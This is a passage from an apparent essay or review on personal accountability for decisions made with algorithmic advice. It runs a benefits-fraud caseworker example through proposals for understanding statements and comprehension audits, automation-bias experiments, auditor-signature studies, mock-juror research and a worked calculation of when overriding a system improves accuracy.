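The claimant wants to hear the reasons for the decision in his case, and an explanation of the score may not supply them. Buijsman reports that in experiments, common techniques for explaining a model, such as listing the inputs that counted most, have done little to improve people's decisions and have not made people better at predicting what the software will do. Explanations that made the advice easier to check worked better in the few studies that tried them. In the benefits office, such an explanation might include a link to the tax record. This would direct the caseworker to evidence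 about the man himself, and if the evidence was good, she could justify the suspension without mentioning the software.

The named person also needs to understand the stakes, because the amount of evidence she needs depends on what she is about to do. A doubtful tax record might justify making a telephone call but not stopping a man's rent.

So to answer for this suspension, she needs to know the reasons for it, what is at stake, and enough about the software's limits to decide how far to trust it. This is much less than opponents of the comprehension account sometimes think it requires, but she did not know all of it.

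### A written statement of understanding

The compliance account still has an advantage, because a supervisor can check whether the named person followed the procedure. Two proposals from 2026 are meant to make understanding checkable too. Both concern decisions about advanced AI systems, which are fewer and larger than decisions about benefits claims.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry that a safety document no longer shows that anyone understands the system it describes. People write these documents under time pressure, and AI can now produce ones that look coherent. They propose that whoever takes the decision should write a Personal Understanding Statement, in which she claims that her understanding is sufficient for that decision and supports the claim with evidence. The statement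 covers four objects:

1. the safety justification, meaning the argument and evidence that the system is safe to deploy;
2. the system and the setting in which people will use it;
3. the decision, including its purpose and what follows if it is wrong;
4. the choice of frame, meaning why she is taking this decision and not some alternative.

A mistake in the choice of frame, the last item in the list, can undermine everything else, because the named person may answer the wrong question well. For example, a caseworker could choose expertly between paying and suspending without ever asking why the form has no option to telephone the claimant.

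For each object, the decision-maker gives evidence of five capabilities. She should be able to *reason* from the evidence to the conclusion, *explain* the argument in her own words, and *predict* how it would fare if some evidence weakened or the system's use changed. She should also be able to *challenge* it with plausible objections and say how she would *revise* it so that it supported the decision. Barrett and colleagues suggest tests such as having her defend the argument without automated help or respond to automated output that is plausible but logically flawed.

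The named person does not have to understand everything herself. When she relies on an expert, she must say so, explain what part the expert's work plays in the argument, and give her reasons for trusting it. Barrett and colleagues call this "warranted deference".

The named person must also keep a register of what she does not understand. For each entry, she records how well she understands it (not at all, only its role, partially or fully) and whether the decision depends on it. She can leave a gap if the decision does not depend on it. Otherwise, she must fill the gap, defer to someone and state why, or decline to decide.

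This is probably the most useful part of the proposal, because it gives people a respectable way to admit ignorance. The caseworker could write that she did not know how the software had matched the tax record to this man. Since the decision depended on that match, she would have to find out or leave his payment unchanged.

A team of four spent twelve weeks trying the method, playing experts and decision-makers at an invented robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent. While preparing the statements, team members found gaps in their own understanding of a safety argument they had helped to write. The wider exercise also changed the company's decision from whether to approve the agent to whether to invest in better controls and more evidence. The team devised tests for all four objects and all five capabilities, but nobody took them, so it is unknown whether people who pass understand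 more, or decide better, than people who fail.

### An oral examination

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose comprehension audits, which would examine people instead of asking them for a statement. They worry that AI now writes so much of the code at leading AI laboratories that researchers may approve work they do not understand.

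1. Auditors, preferably from outside the laboratory, choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change in how the laboratory trains a model. They pick some at random and some because there are signs that nobody looked closely.
2. They study the work and prepare questions before telling the people responsible for it.
3. They call those people to a meeting at short notice, for perhaps ninety minutes. The contributors may use AI tools to find and display their work but not to analyse it or produce answers.
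4. They award a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. One critical gap in knowledge is enough for a failure.
5. After a failure, the laboratory must halt the release of any system that depends on the work until the contributors put the problem right. Repeated failures can cost their whole unit its authority to release anything. The contributors can appeal, but the halt normally stays in force meanwhile.

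How well the contributors must understand the work depends on the subject. They must thoroughly understand the design, how the software behaves and the process that led to it, and they must be familiar with the findings and the analysis of results. They need to understand the model's internals only as well as the industry generally does, which is to a limited extent. This largely answers the objection that modern AI is impossible to understand. The auditors also try to establish what people understood when they approved the work, and discount what they have learned since.

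Auditors can find a widespread problem without examining everything. If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of catching at least one failure, because the chance that all 17 pass is 0.75^17, or less than 1%. If one in twenty would fail, it takes 90 audits for the same chance.

Bodkin and colleagues argue that somebody on the team must be able to answer each important question about a contribution, but that no one named person should have to answer them all. That seems right for research, which nobody does alone, but the benefits office shows a risk. An engineer knows that the software confuses people with the same name, and the caseworker knows that the claimant has a common name. Each can answer every question about her own work, but nobody has put the two facts together. Auditors would have to ask about the connection, and an agency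 might still want one named person responsible for making it.

No laboratory has tried the audits, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that their grading standards need refinement through use.

### Cost, rehearsed answers and trust in experts

An agency that gives its caseworkers six minutes per file will not spend ninety minutes examining each one. It could examine a few randomly chosen decisions every month, or require one careful statement of understanding from the manager who sets the threshold. Because the threshold affects every claim, that statement would add little work per claimant.

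People can learn to sound as if they understand, and Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) warn in *Understanding-First AI Engineering* that assessors may mistake rehearsed responses for understanding. Short notice and follow-up questions help, but an oral examination still favours people who talk well. Bodkin and colleagues tell auditors to allow for anxiety, disability and language. A better test for a caseworker might be to change a detail in a practice file, such as the date of birth on the tax record, and see whether her decision changes. Barrett and colleagues likewise suspect that the ability to predict will be particularly important.

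A director may also trust her head of technology, who trusts the engineers. Barrett and colleagues leave open how the director could show that such a chain of trust is justified. But if it is acceptable to defer to an engineer, one might ask why a caseworker cannot defer to the software.

*Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026), a paper on AI agents in computer security, gives some reasons to treat AI systems differently from human colleagues. A manager can question a colleague who approved something, and discipline her if necessary. Colleagues also tend to say when they are unsure. Nobody is responsible for what software does unless somebody assigns that responsibility to a person, and the answers of current AI systems sound much the same whether or not they are well founded. A fraud score has a similar defect, since an 82 based on a solid match looks the same as an 82 based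 on a coincidence of names.

Explanations can also harm the people who receive them. If the screen lists five factors behind the score, a manager can say afterwards that the caseworker was warned, even if she had no more time or authority than before. A letter saying that the claimant lost his payment because his income records disagreed may imply that he should have corrected them, although he had never seen the other man's record. An explanation should add to someone's responsibility only if they could have acted on it.

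Bodkin and colleagues guard against this by ruling out discipline or bad performance reviews for people who fail an audit, so that the consequences fall on the release. A Personal Understanding Statement would need similar protection. Without it, a caseworker who honestly listed what she did not understand would be providing evidence that could be used against her.

### How a procedure turns into a signature

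The compliance account is most plausible when the steps require some judgement, but that requirement is hard to maintain. Suppose caseworkers are required to consider the payslips. A supervisor cannot observe whether they do this, so the agency adds a box for them to tick. Managers then count ticked boxes and closed files. A caseworker who spends twenty minutes on the payslips looks slow, and on the record her tick is identical to that of someone who never opened them. New staff learn the job from people who have stopped reading the payslips. Eventually, without anyone deciding that the evidence did not matter, caseworkers routinely sign decisions that match the score, while the agency's compliance figures remain excellent.

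Bodkin and colleagues found a pattern that may resemble an early stage of this in open-source AI projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and review each other's changes. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, another person consistently gave a formal review to about 80% of changes with no detectable AI use, excluding those from accounts that submit in bulk. But reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell to 46% of their earlier rate. For changes with detectable AI use, the comment rate fell to 36% of that baseline.

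Comments are a rough measure of attention, and programmers were submitting far more code by the end, some of which may have needed little comment. Still, a manager who checked only whether a review had taken place would have missed the change.

Requirements to show understanding can become a formality in the same way. Staff could copy last month's Personal Understanding Statement and change the date. A live examiner makes this harder, which is a large part of the reason for paying extra for one.

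### Where the two accounts disagree about the caseworker

If the caseworker follows the steps and can defend her reasons, she meets the standard set by both accounts, even if the decision turns out to be wrong. The accounts differ on the actual case, in which she followed the steps but cannot defend her reasons. On the compliance account, any complaint should go to whoever wrote the manual. On the comprehension account, she still owes the claimant a justification, and citing the manual does not provide one.

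Taken literally, though, the comprehension account makes the named person accountable only for decisions she understood. This has the odd result that she has less to answer for the less she understands. A caseworker who never opened the tax record would be better off than one who opened it and misread it.

The account needs to give the named person a duty to understand the advice or refuse to sign. Zhu and colleagues similarly argue that an organisation may remain responsible despite its ignorance if it was obliged to obtain the knowledge. If the caseworker had the record and enough time, she must answer for not looking. If she had neither, the director who gave her the job must explain why. This is similar to the tracing condition, which also takes into account earlier choices by other people.

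The accounts also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose a second caseworker ignores the form, calls the claimant, learns that he has never worked in the other city, checks the date of birth and pays him. She passes on the comprehension account because she can give a good reason for her decision, but fails on the compliance account because she ignored the form.

That failure matters because the next claimant may get a caseworker who does not telephone. And if the second caseworker had been paying her friends' claims, the missing form might have been the auditor's only clue. Following a procedure guards against favouritism and fraud as well as ignorance, so an agency has reason to require it even of people who understand what they are doing.

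### Understanding to suit the role

Between these accounts is the view that people should understand as much as their role requires. Zhu and colleagues say that the adequacy of someone's understanding depends on who she is, what she is trying to understand and for what purpose. Dykstra develops the idea for systems that no single person can fully understand. Partial understanding is accountable, he argues, only if

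- it has a stated scope and stated assumptions;
- other people can inspect the evidence for it;
- someone is responsible for each claim and decision;
- the remaining unknowns are visible;
- the people concerned can act on it;
- someone keeps it up to date as the system changes.

In the benefits office, the division might look like this.

| Person | What she should understand | What she should be able to answer |
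|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | The evidence in the claim, the score's known weak points, the effect of suspension | Why stop this man's payment? |
| Manager who sets the threshold | How many honest and fraudulent claims fall on each side of it | Why 75 and not 85? |
| Director | The test results, what the tests left out, who is responsible for what | Why use this software at all? |
| Engineer | How the software matches records, and when it fails | Why did it confuse two men? |

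This is more reasonable than asking the caseworker to understand everything, but an agency could abuse it by defining her job as only recording the score and selecting an option, since she would then already understand everything her role requires. To prevent this, the agency would have to start from its duty to give the claimant a reason for stopping his payment, and make sure that somebody's role includes having that reason.

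Buijsman suggests changing what the software does. He thinks people must be able to explain the decision, not the model, so he would avoid software whose output is more or less the decision itself. One system he describes helps doctors assess suspected sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, by proposing hypotheses and further tests. The doctors then make a diagnosis from tests they understand. He also describes a health insurer whose software automatically pays claims that score well and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without its help. An employee therefore makes every rejection and can explain it to the claimant.

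A benefits agency could copy the insurer. The software would pay the straightforward claims, and the agency would justify those payments by regularly checking that the software was reliable. For the other claims, the caseworker would receive the claimant's file with no score or recommendation. She would know that the software had not cleared him, which might make her suspicious, but to suspend his payment she would have to find a reason in the file.

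## Does personal accountability change how people use algorithmic advice?

An agency that shows its caseworkers a fraud score wants them to sign their decisions partly because it hopes that a caseworker who may have to explain a suspension to a tribunal will open the tax record and notice the wrong date of birth. Since the 1980s, psychologists have studied whether accountability makes people more careful, but only some of their experiments involve automated advice.

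### What accountability is made of

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews the research and separates several aspects of accountability that people usually treat as one. A person is identifiable if others can connect her with what she did. She may also expect them to evaluate it, and she may expect to have to give reasons for it.

An agency can make a caseworker identifiable without evaluating her or asking for her reasons, for example by having her sign decisions that nobody follows up. A manager can also evaluate her by counting the files she closes, without asking for her reasons.

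*Identifiability* seems to need the other ingredients of accountability to have an effect. *How does accountability reduce self-enhancement?* starts from an earlier finding that people rate themselves less generously when they must defend the ratings to someone. Its experiment found that expecting an evaluation lowered self-ratings by making people think about their weaknesses. Rating oneself is very different from deciding a benefits claim, but the mechanism is plausible there too. A caseworker who expects questions has a reason to look for weak points in her decision, which she lacks if her name is only recorded in a database.

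Even all three ingredients together do not reliably improve judgment. Lerner and Tetlock concluded that people think harder and more self-critically mainly when they learn that they will be accountable before they form an opinion, and when their audience

- has views they do not know;
- wants accuracy;
- cares how they decided, and not only what happened;
- is reasonably well informed;
- has a legitimate reason to ask.

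Under other conditions, accountability may have no effect or make a bias worse. Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger found in 1989 that people who had to justify their predictions gave more weight to irrelevant information. An accountable caseworker might give weight to a harmless oddity in a file because she does not want to be the person who ignored it.

People also adapt to what they think their audience wants. *Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability* (1989) tested three ways they do this. People who knew the audience's views and had not yet committed to a position tended to move towards those views, which took little effort. People who did not know the audience's views thought more flexibly and anticipated objections, which Tetlock calls "preemptive self-criticism". People who had already taken a position put their effort into defending it.

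All three could happen in the benefits office. If the caseworker knows that her manager wants every claim above 75 suspended, she can satisfy him without opening the file. If a reviewer whose opinion she cannot guess may ask about any of today's decisions, she has a reason to look for mistakes before she signs. If she hears about the review only after signing, she will probably look for evidence that the claimant deserved to lose his payment.

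Professionals conform in this way too. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting in which staff from several advertising agencies discussed an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they felt accountable to, rather than the most accurate information.

### Answering for the process or the outcome

The reviewer could ask the caseworker how she reached her decision, or only whether it turned out to be right. Psychologists call these process accountability and outcome accountability. Research, including a 1996 comparison by Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates, suggests that process accountability improves performance while outcome accountability does not.

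One likely explanation is that a person under outcome accountability knows she will face consequences for mistakes but gets no help in avoiding them. The outcome may also depend on things she cannot see. A caseworker can suspend a claim on good evidence and still be wrong, and she will often be right even if she never opens the file. If she has to explain how she weighed the payslips against the tax record, she at least knows what to look at.

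Process accountability in this sense requires the caseworker to explain her reasoning as well as show that she followed the steps, which is more than the compliance account requires. It can still become a matter of counting completed forms, and the agency may have chosen a poor process to begin with. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers discuss the trade-offs in designing such systems for intelligence agencies and warn that accountability is "no panacea".

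### Students and pilots in flight simulators

The first experiments on accountability and automated advice came from aviation. They distinguished two kinds of automation bias. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated aid did not report it, and a commission error is following the aid's instruction without checking it against better information, or despite that information.

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured how common these errors were when nobody tried to prevent them. Eighty students performed a simplified flying task in which they had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering a red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to report six events and gave the wrong instruction for another six.

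| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Unreported events missed, out of 6 | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses, out of 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aid improved performance overall, although the students who had it missed events that almost everyone without it noticed. They also followed most of its wrong instructions, even though the experimenter had told them that the aid could be wrong and the gauges were always right. On average they guessed that its instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so it seems that people can doubt a system and still not check it.

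Accountability might lead people to check algorithmic advice. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, studied two groups of people and found that those who perceived themselves as accountable showed less automation bias.

Two years later, in *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested 25 experienced airline pilots in simulated flights where they could make both kinds of error. The experimenters varied whether the pilots would have to account for their performance, and this made no significant difference. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors.

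The correlation is weak evidence that accountability works once people feel accountable, because the experimenters did not decide which pilots would feel that way. A conscientious pilot may both feel accountable and check her instruments, without the feeling causing the checking. A pilot who has just checked everything may also be more inclined to say afterwards that she felt accountable. Mosier and colleagues also found the pattern in an after-the-fact analysis of a small sample, where chance patterns are easy to find.

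The failed manipulation doesn't prove that accountability has no effect, either. A sample of 25 pilots is too small to detect a modest effect. Airline pilots can also lose their licences and are used to having their performance examined, so a researcher's announcement may have added little to the accountability they already felt.

When the pilots described how they had decided, they also tended to remember cues that they expected but that had not been there. This is worrying for anyone who relies on people to explain their decisions later. The caseworker normally reads the payslips, so she might sincerely tell the tribunal that she had read them when she had not.

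In 2000 Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published stronger evidence that accountability helps, from an experiment with students. Participants who were made accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. Because the researchers assigned the accountability, differences in conscientiousness are a much less likely explanation than they were for the pilots.

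The two results may be compatible. Students have little reason to care about a simulated aircraft until someone tells them they must answer for it, whereas pilots already care. If so, requiring a signature would most affect people who do not yet regard the decision as theirs, and would have little effect on a caseworker who already worries about her claimants. This is a guess, because the experiments also differed in their tasks and sample sizes.

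In a related experiment, two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. If an agency asks for two signatures on each suspension, each caseworker may rely on the other.

### Telling people that the decision is theirs

In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested a message much like one an agency might put in its staff manual. They asked 93 people, 90% of them full-time students, to imagine working in human resources. Each person had to fill two vacancies, one for a head of marketing and one for a branch manager at a psychosocial facility. For each vacancy, they picked five of ten applicants using a dashboard that rated how suitable the applicants were.

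Each task included three deliberate mistakes in the dashboard's ratings. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement, and it underrated one because it did not recognise the applicant's academic title. Participants could discover the mistakes only by opening each applicant's pages. They had up to ten minutes for each task, and the software logged their time, clicks and page visits.

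Kupfer and colleagues randomly assigned the participants to three groups. A control group learned only how the dashboard worked. A second group also learned that similar systems made errors and that it was essential to check all the relevant information. A third learned that European data protection law required them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the selection, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

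| Average | Control | Warned of errors | Told they were responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages visited, first task | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Seconds reading interview transcripts, second task | 15 | 32 | 18 |
| Correct choices out of 5, first task | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Correct choices out of 5, second task | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

The warning about errors increased some kinds of checking. The message about responsibility had no significant effect on any of them, although it told people they would have to give reasons. Neither message significantly improved people's choices.

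The last result needs some care because the control group already chose more than four of the five best applicants, leaving little room for improvement. Across all groups, participants who looked at more of the applicants' pages tended to choose better. This is another correlation, and careful people may be better at choosing anyway, but it fits the idea that checking helps.

The experiment was also too small to rule out an effect of responsibility. In the first task, the 95% confidence interval for the message's effect ran from about four fewer detailed pages visited to eight more. Kupfer and colleagues point out that participants in experiments often expect to be evaluated anyway. The control group may therefore have felt fairly responsible too.

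The responsibility group agreed more strongly than the control group that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible (3.50 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but the two groups' logged checking did not differ significantly. This is another reason to be wary of the pilots' reports that they felt accountable, and of any agency's attempt to measure oversight by asking its staff whether they take responsibility for their decisions.

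Both messages told people to verify the dashboard's assessment, but a warning about errors might work better because it also explained why the assessment might be wrong and told people to check all the relevant information. For example, a caseworker who hears that the software confuses people with the same name knows what to compare. Hearing only that the decision is hers gives her a reason to be careful but doesn't tell her what to look for.

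A general warning does not guarantee that people will question a system's advice, since Skitka's students knew that their aid was fallible and followed it anyway. In other experiments, which Kupfer and colleagues review, people who experienced the system's errors during training relied on it less afterwards. An agency that plants errors in practice files to test its caseworkers could use the same files to train new caseworkers.

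### Raising the stakes

Accountability also puts people under pressure, which researchers can create in other ways. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) used money and time to create it. They asked 302 online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, a task at which people do little better than chance. Each worker judged a review, saw the software's opinion, and then kept or changed their answer. The researchers chose the reviews so that the software misjudged half of them.

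Everyone judged eight reviews in each of three conditions. In the first they earned 50 cents for each correct answer. In the second they also lost 80 cents for each wrong one. In the third they earned the 50 cents only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds.

The threat of losing money made people take 40% longer over their first answer and 10% longer to consider the software's advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. Haduong and Smith also measured how often people accepted good advice when their first answer was wrong and rejected bad advice when it was right. Neither improved consistently, and without an explanation of the advice, people became somewhat worse at rejecting bad advice.

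The time limit did more harm. People rushed, taking about 20 of their 30 seconds, and used the advice less well. One participant reported going along with the software on the timed reviews and looking for typing errors and missing punctuation on the untimed ones.

Nobody in this experiment had to explain an answer, so it tests the effect of pressure rather than accountability. But it shows that extra effort helps only when people have useful information to examine. Most people can't tell who wrote a hotel review by studying it for another ten seconds, and a caseworker who sees only a score likewise gains little from studying it longer.

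Haduong and Smith also describe a 2023 survey of managers with real responsibilities, by Lior Gazit and colleagues, in which the pressure of responsibility overrode logical reasoning and led managers to make poorer use of AI advice. What managers say in a survey may differ from what they do at work.

### What happened when auditors had to give their names

Laboratory experiments last about an hour and don't put participants' careers at risk. The rules on naming auditors provide a longer test, with real reputations at stake. A company's auditor is usually a large firm, and many countries long let the firm sign the audit report in its own name. Britain began requiring the partner in charge to sign personally for financial years starting from April 2008.

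Joseph Carcello and Chan Li examined the effects in 2013. After the change, British companies had smaller abnormal accruals. These are accounting adjustments that differ from what a company's circumstances would predict, and they can be a sign that managers are manipulating profits. Fewer companies narrowly met an earnings target. Auditors issued more qualified reports, in which they decline to give the accounts a clean opinion. Audit fees also rose, which could mean that partners did more work or charged for the added personal risk.

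The United States chose a weaker rule. Since 2017, audit firms have had to report the partner's name to the regulator, which publishes it in a searchable database, but the partner does not have to sign the audit report. In 2019, Lauren Cunningham, Chan Li and colleagues compared companies before and after the change, using several control groups, and found little evidence that the rule affected audit quality or fees.

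One explanation for the difference is that signing a report affects people more than being named in a database. A partner must sign each report when she approves it, whereas a colleague can fill in a database form for her later. This fits the idea that accountability works best when it applies before a person commits to a decision. But Allen Blay and colleagues examined a Dutch signature requirement in 2014 and found no clear improvement in audit quality, so a signature alone cannot be enough.

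The British rule's effect is also hard to isolate because the rule arrived with the financial crisis, which gave companies and auditors other reasons to become cautious in 2008 and 2009. Carcello and Li used comparison companies to allow for this, but this works only if the crisis would have affected both groups in the same way without the rule. The American study covered calmer years, but it looked only at the rule's first effects, and partners might change their habits later as investors learn to use the database.

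The partners' prior accountability also matters. American partners already faced inspections by the regulator, and the committees that hired them knew who they were. Publishing their names gave investors new information but may have changed little for the partners.

These studies measure audit quality through signs such as accruals, because nobody can observe it directly. On balance, they suggest that naming the auditor sometimes has some effect, but that an institution should not count on it. Naming a caseworker seems less likely to help, because a caseworker, unlike an auditor, can't charge a higher fee for the extra time that more careful work takes.

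### What people expect to be blamed for

Accountability may make people try harder, but it also gives them a reason to protect themselves. How they do so depends on what they think others will blame them for. Researchers have studied this in doctors who receive advice from software, because a doctor may have to defend a decision before a jury.

Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to act as jurors. Each read one of four stories in which software recommended a drug dose to a doctor and the patient came to harm. The software recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the recommendation.

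When the software recommended standard care, jurors judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended something unusual, rejecting the advice and giving the standard treatment did not protect the doctor in the same way. Jurors seem to have given credit both for following normal practice and for following the software, so when the two conflicted, neither choice gave the doctor a clear advantage.

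For a doctor who thinks mostly about lawsuits, accepting the advice was therefore safer in one case and not clearly riskier in the other. This matters because the software can be wrong, and worry about lawsuits might discourage a doctor from departing from a standard recommendation when she has noticed something unusual about the patient.

Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) studied radiologists who miss something. More than 1,300 American adults read about a radiologist whom a patient was suing for overlooking either a brain bleed or a cancer. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used software and whether it had detected the problem. These are the approximate shares of participants who sided with the patient in the case of the brain bleed:

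| What the software did | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| There was no software | 56% |
| It also missed the bleed | 50% |
| It flagged the bleed | 73% |
| It flagged the bleed, and jurors learned how often its flags were false | 49% |

The radiologist missed the bleed in every version. Jurors were much harsher when the software had caught it, but they showed no statistically significant leniency when the software had missed it too. The cancer case showed the same pattern, although the information about false flags made less difference there.

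It is not entirely unfair to blame a radiologist more for missing a bleed that the software flagged. A flag is evidence, and someone who ignores evidence may be more at fault than someone who never had it. But a flag's value depends on how often the software flags healthy scans. If most of its flags are false, a sensible radiologist will reject most of them and will occasionally be wrong. A juror who hears only about the flag that was correct will find it easy to blame the radiologist.

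These participants read short scenarios on a screen, without hearing expert witnesses or deliberating with other jurors, and most negligence claims never reach a jury. But a radiologist's behaviour depends less on what a jury would actually decide than on what the radiologist expects it to decide.

### Why it can be safer to follow bad advice

Suppose the caseworker reads the payslips and thinks the score is probably wrong. She can follow the software's recommendation or override it. Let *p* be her estimate of the chance that the recommendation is wrong, *F* the blame she expects if she follows a wrong recommendation, and *O* the blame she expects if she overrides a correct one.

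If she follows the recommendation, her expected blame is *p* × *F*. If she overrides it, her expected blame is (1 − *p*) × *O*. Someone who cared only about avoiding blame would therefore override only when

*p* > *O* / (*O* + *F*).

If she expects equal blame for wrongly overriding the recommendation and wrongly following it, she will override whenever she thinks it is more likely wrong than right. But if she expects four times as much blame for a mistaken override, because she would have ignored a warning anyone can see in the file, she will override only when she is more than 80% sure the recommendation is wrong. It will then be rational for her to let a claimant lose his payment even though she thinks he is 75% likely to be honest.

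This is defensive conformity, following advice because it is easier to defend rather than because one believes it. A defensive caseworker, unlike one with automation bias, may study the payslips, conclude that the man is honest, and suspend him anyway. Accountability might cure automation bias while causing defensive conformity.

The blame a caseworker expects also depends on how likely each mistake is to be discovered. Suppose the reprimand is the same for both mistakes, but auditors discover half of the fraudulent claims she pays, while only one in ten wrongly suspended claimants appeals. Then *O* is five times *F*, and she needs to be more than 83% sure the system is wrong before she overrides it. This could happen even if no manager told her to follow the software.

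Suppose an agency thinks stopping an honest claimant's rent money is twice as bad as paying a fraudulent claim. It should then want her to override a recommended suspension whenever the chance that it is wrong exceeds one third. In the earlier example, two in five of the software's recommended suspensions were wrong, so she should pay those claims unless the file gives her further reason for suspicion. But the fear of blame pushes her strongly towards suspending them.

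The calculation is deliberately crude. It ignores that most caseworkers also care about claimants and that some would accept a reprimand to avoid an injustice. The mock-juror studies support the assumption about blame, but they do not measure how many people act on it, because no participant had to choose between following advice and overriding it. The experiments on audiences suggest that such behaviour is likely, since people who knew what their audience wanted tended to provide it.

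Defensive decision-makers do not always follow the software's advice, however. A radiologist who fears a lawsuit has good reason to act on the software's flags, but jurors gave him no clear protection when the software wrongly cleared a scan. His safest course may be to order another test whenever either he or the software finds something suspicious. The patient then faces anxiety and unnecessary procedures, but the radiologist is much less likely to be sued for those.

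People may even override the system to protect themselves. If an inspector assumes that a caseworker who never disagrees with the software isn't checking its advice, the caseworker can protect herself by rejecting a few recommendations each month, whether or not they are wrong. Stephenson and Gersen (2023), in *Over-Accountability*, treat such effects as part of a wider problem in government, where holding officials accountable can distort their decisions as well as improve them.

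People at risk of becoming a moral crumple zone can often see that risk. If an agency blames the nearest person for every visible mistake, its caseworkers learn to follow the software, so that when they are wrong, the software is wrong too. The Tech Policy Press commentary *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* argues that people get worse at detecting errors over time when questioning the system is more trouble than independent checking seems to be worth.

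An agency can change those burdens. Asking a caseworker for a written reason only when she overrides the software makes overriding slower and creates a document that someone can later use against her. Asking for a one-sentence reason for every decision would remove that difference, though it would use some of her six minutes. Randomly reviewing a few files would take less time, but the reviews would need to include plenty of files in which she followed the score. She would need to know about the reviews before she opened the files, and the reviewer should not tell her beforehand which answer he prefers.

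## When does overriding the system lead to better decisions?

Even a caseworker with nothing to fear from her manager has to decide whether to trust her own judgment over the score. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl described a clear case for overriding a formula. The formula predicts that a professor will very probably go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg, which the formula doesn't take into account. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula.

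The caseworker can see from the wrong date of birth that the tax record belongs to someone else. The date is a "broken leg", a decisive fact that the software failed to take into account. Overrides are disputed because not all of them rest on such clear evidence.

### Too many broken legs

Most of Meehl's evidence was against overriding. By 1954 about 20 studies had compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas, and the formulas did at least as well in every one. In his 1996 preface, which Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl counted 136 studies, of which no more than 5% favoured the clinicians.

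Improving on a formula's answer should be easier than beating the formula without seeing it. In principle, someone who sees the answer can do better than the formula alone by overriding it only when she knows an important fact it leaves out, such as a broken leg that will keep a person at home. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl replied in 1989 that people find too many such exceptions. When clinicians were free to override a formula, they corrected some of its mistakes but changed more of its right answers to wrong ones.

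One example from Dawes, Faust and Meehl was the diagnosis of progressive brain dysfunction from intelligence tests. A formula classified 83% of new cases correctly. Experienced clinicians got 58% right from the same test results and 75% when they also saw the formula's conclusion, so they would have done better by always following it. Dawes and his colleagues thought that clinicians who overrode formulas more sparingly might gain an advantage, but said that nobody had tested this properly.

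A broken leg is unusually strong evidence, because a doctor can confirm it and it makes a trip to the cinema very unlikely whatever else is true of the professor. Most of what a caseworker notices is weaker. The software may have no record that a claimant sounded nervous on the telephone, but plenty of honest people are nervous when a benefits office calls. She can easily assume that a fact should change the decision just because the software lacks it.

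### The override condition

Overriding changes nothing in the cases where the person follows the system. Its effect on accuracy therefore depends only on how often she overrides and on who is right when she does:

final accuracy = system accuracy + share overridden × (human accuracy − system accuracy)

Both figures in the brackets cover only the overridden cases, and the formula does not include the person's accuracy across all cases. She could be less accurate than the software overall and still improve its decisions, if she overrides it only where she is more accurate.

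When a decision has two possible answers, rejecting the wrong one leaves the right one. So if the system is right in 40% of the cases a person overrides, the person is right in the other 60%. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, overriding improves decisions overall only when the system is wrong in more than half of the cases the person overrides.

Suppose the software decides 850 of 1,000 claims correctly, and the caseworker overrides it in 100.

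| Overridden cases the system had right | Mistakes corrected | Mistakes added | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 40 | 87% |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 85% |
| 70 | 30 | 70 | 81% |
| 85 | 15 | 85 | 78% |

The last row is roughly what would happen if she chose the 100 cases at random, since the software is wrong in 15% of all claims. In the row above, she is twice as good as chance at finding its mistakes, but she still lowers accuracy by four percentage points. She can truthfully recall 30 occasions on which she correctly overruled the software, which may be why capable people overestimate the value of their overrides.

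The condition also limits how often a caseworker can usefully override the software. The software makes 150 mistakes, so even a caseworker who found all of them would do harm by overriding more than 300 cases. If a new version made only 20 mistakes, the limit would be 40. More than half of her overrides would still have to correct mistakes, even though only one decision in fifty would be wrong.

With more than two options the test is stricter. A doctor who correctly rejects the recommended dose can still choose another wrong one.

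Mistakes are seldom equally bad. Suppose a wrong denial does four times as much harm as a wrong grant, because an honest claimant may lose their home while the agency loses one payment. If *p* is the chance that a recommended denial is wrong, overriding it does less expected harm when 4*p* > 1 − *p*, or when *p* exceeds 20%. Overriding a recommended grant does less expected harm only when the chance that the grant is wrong exceeds 80%.

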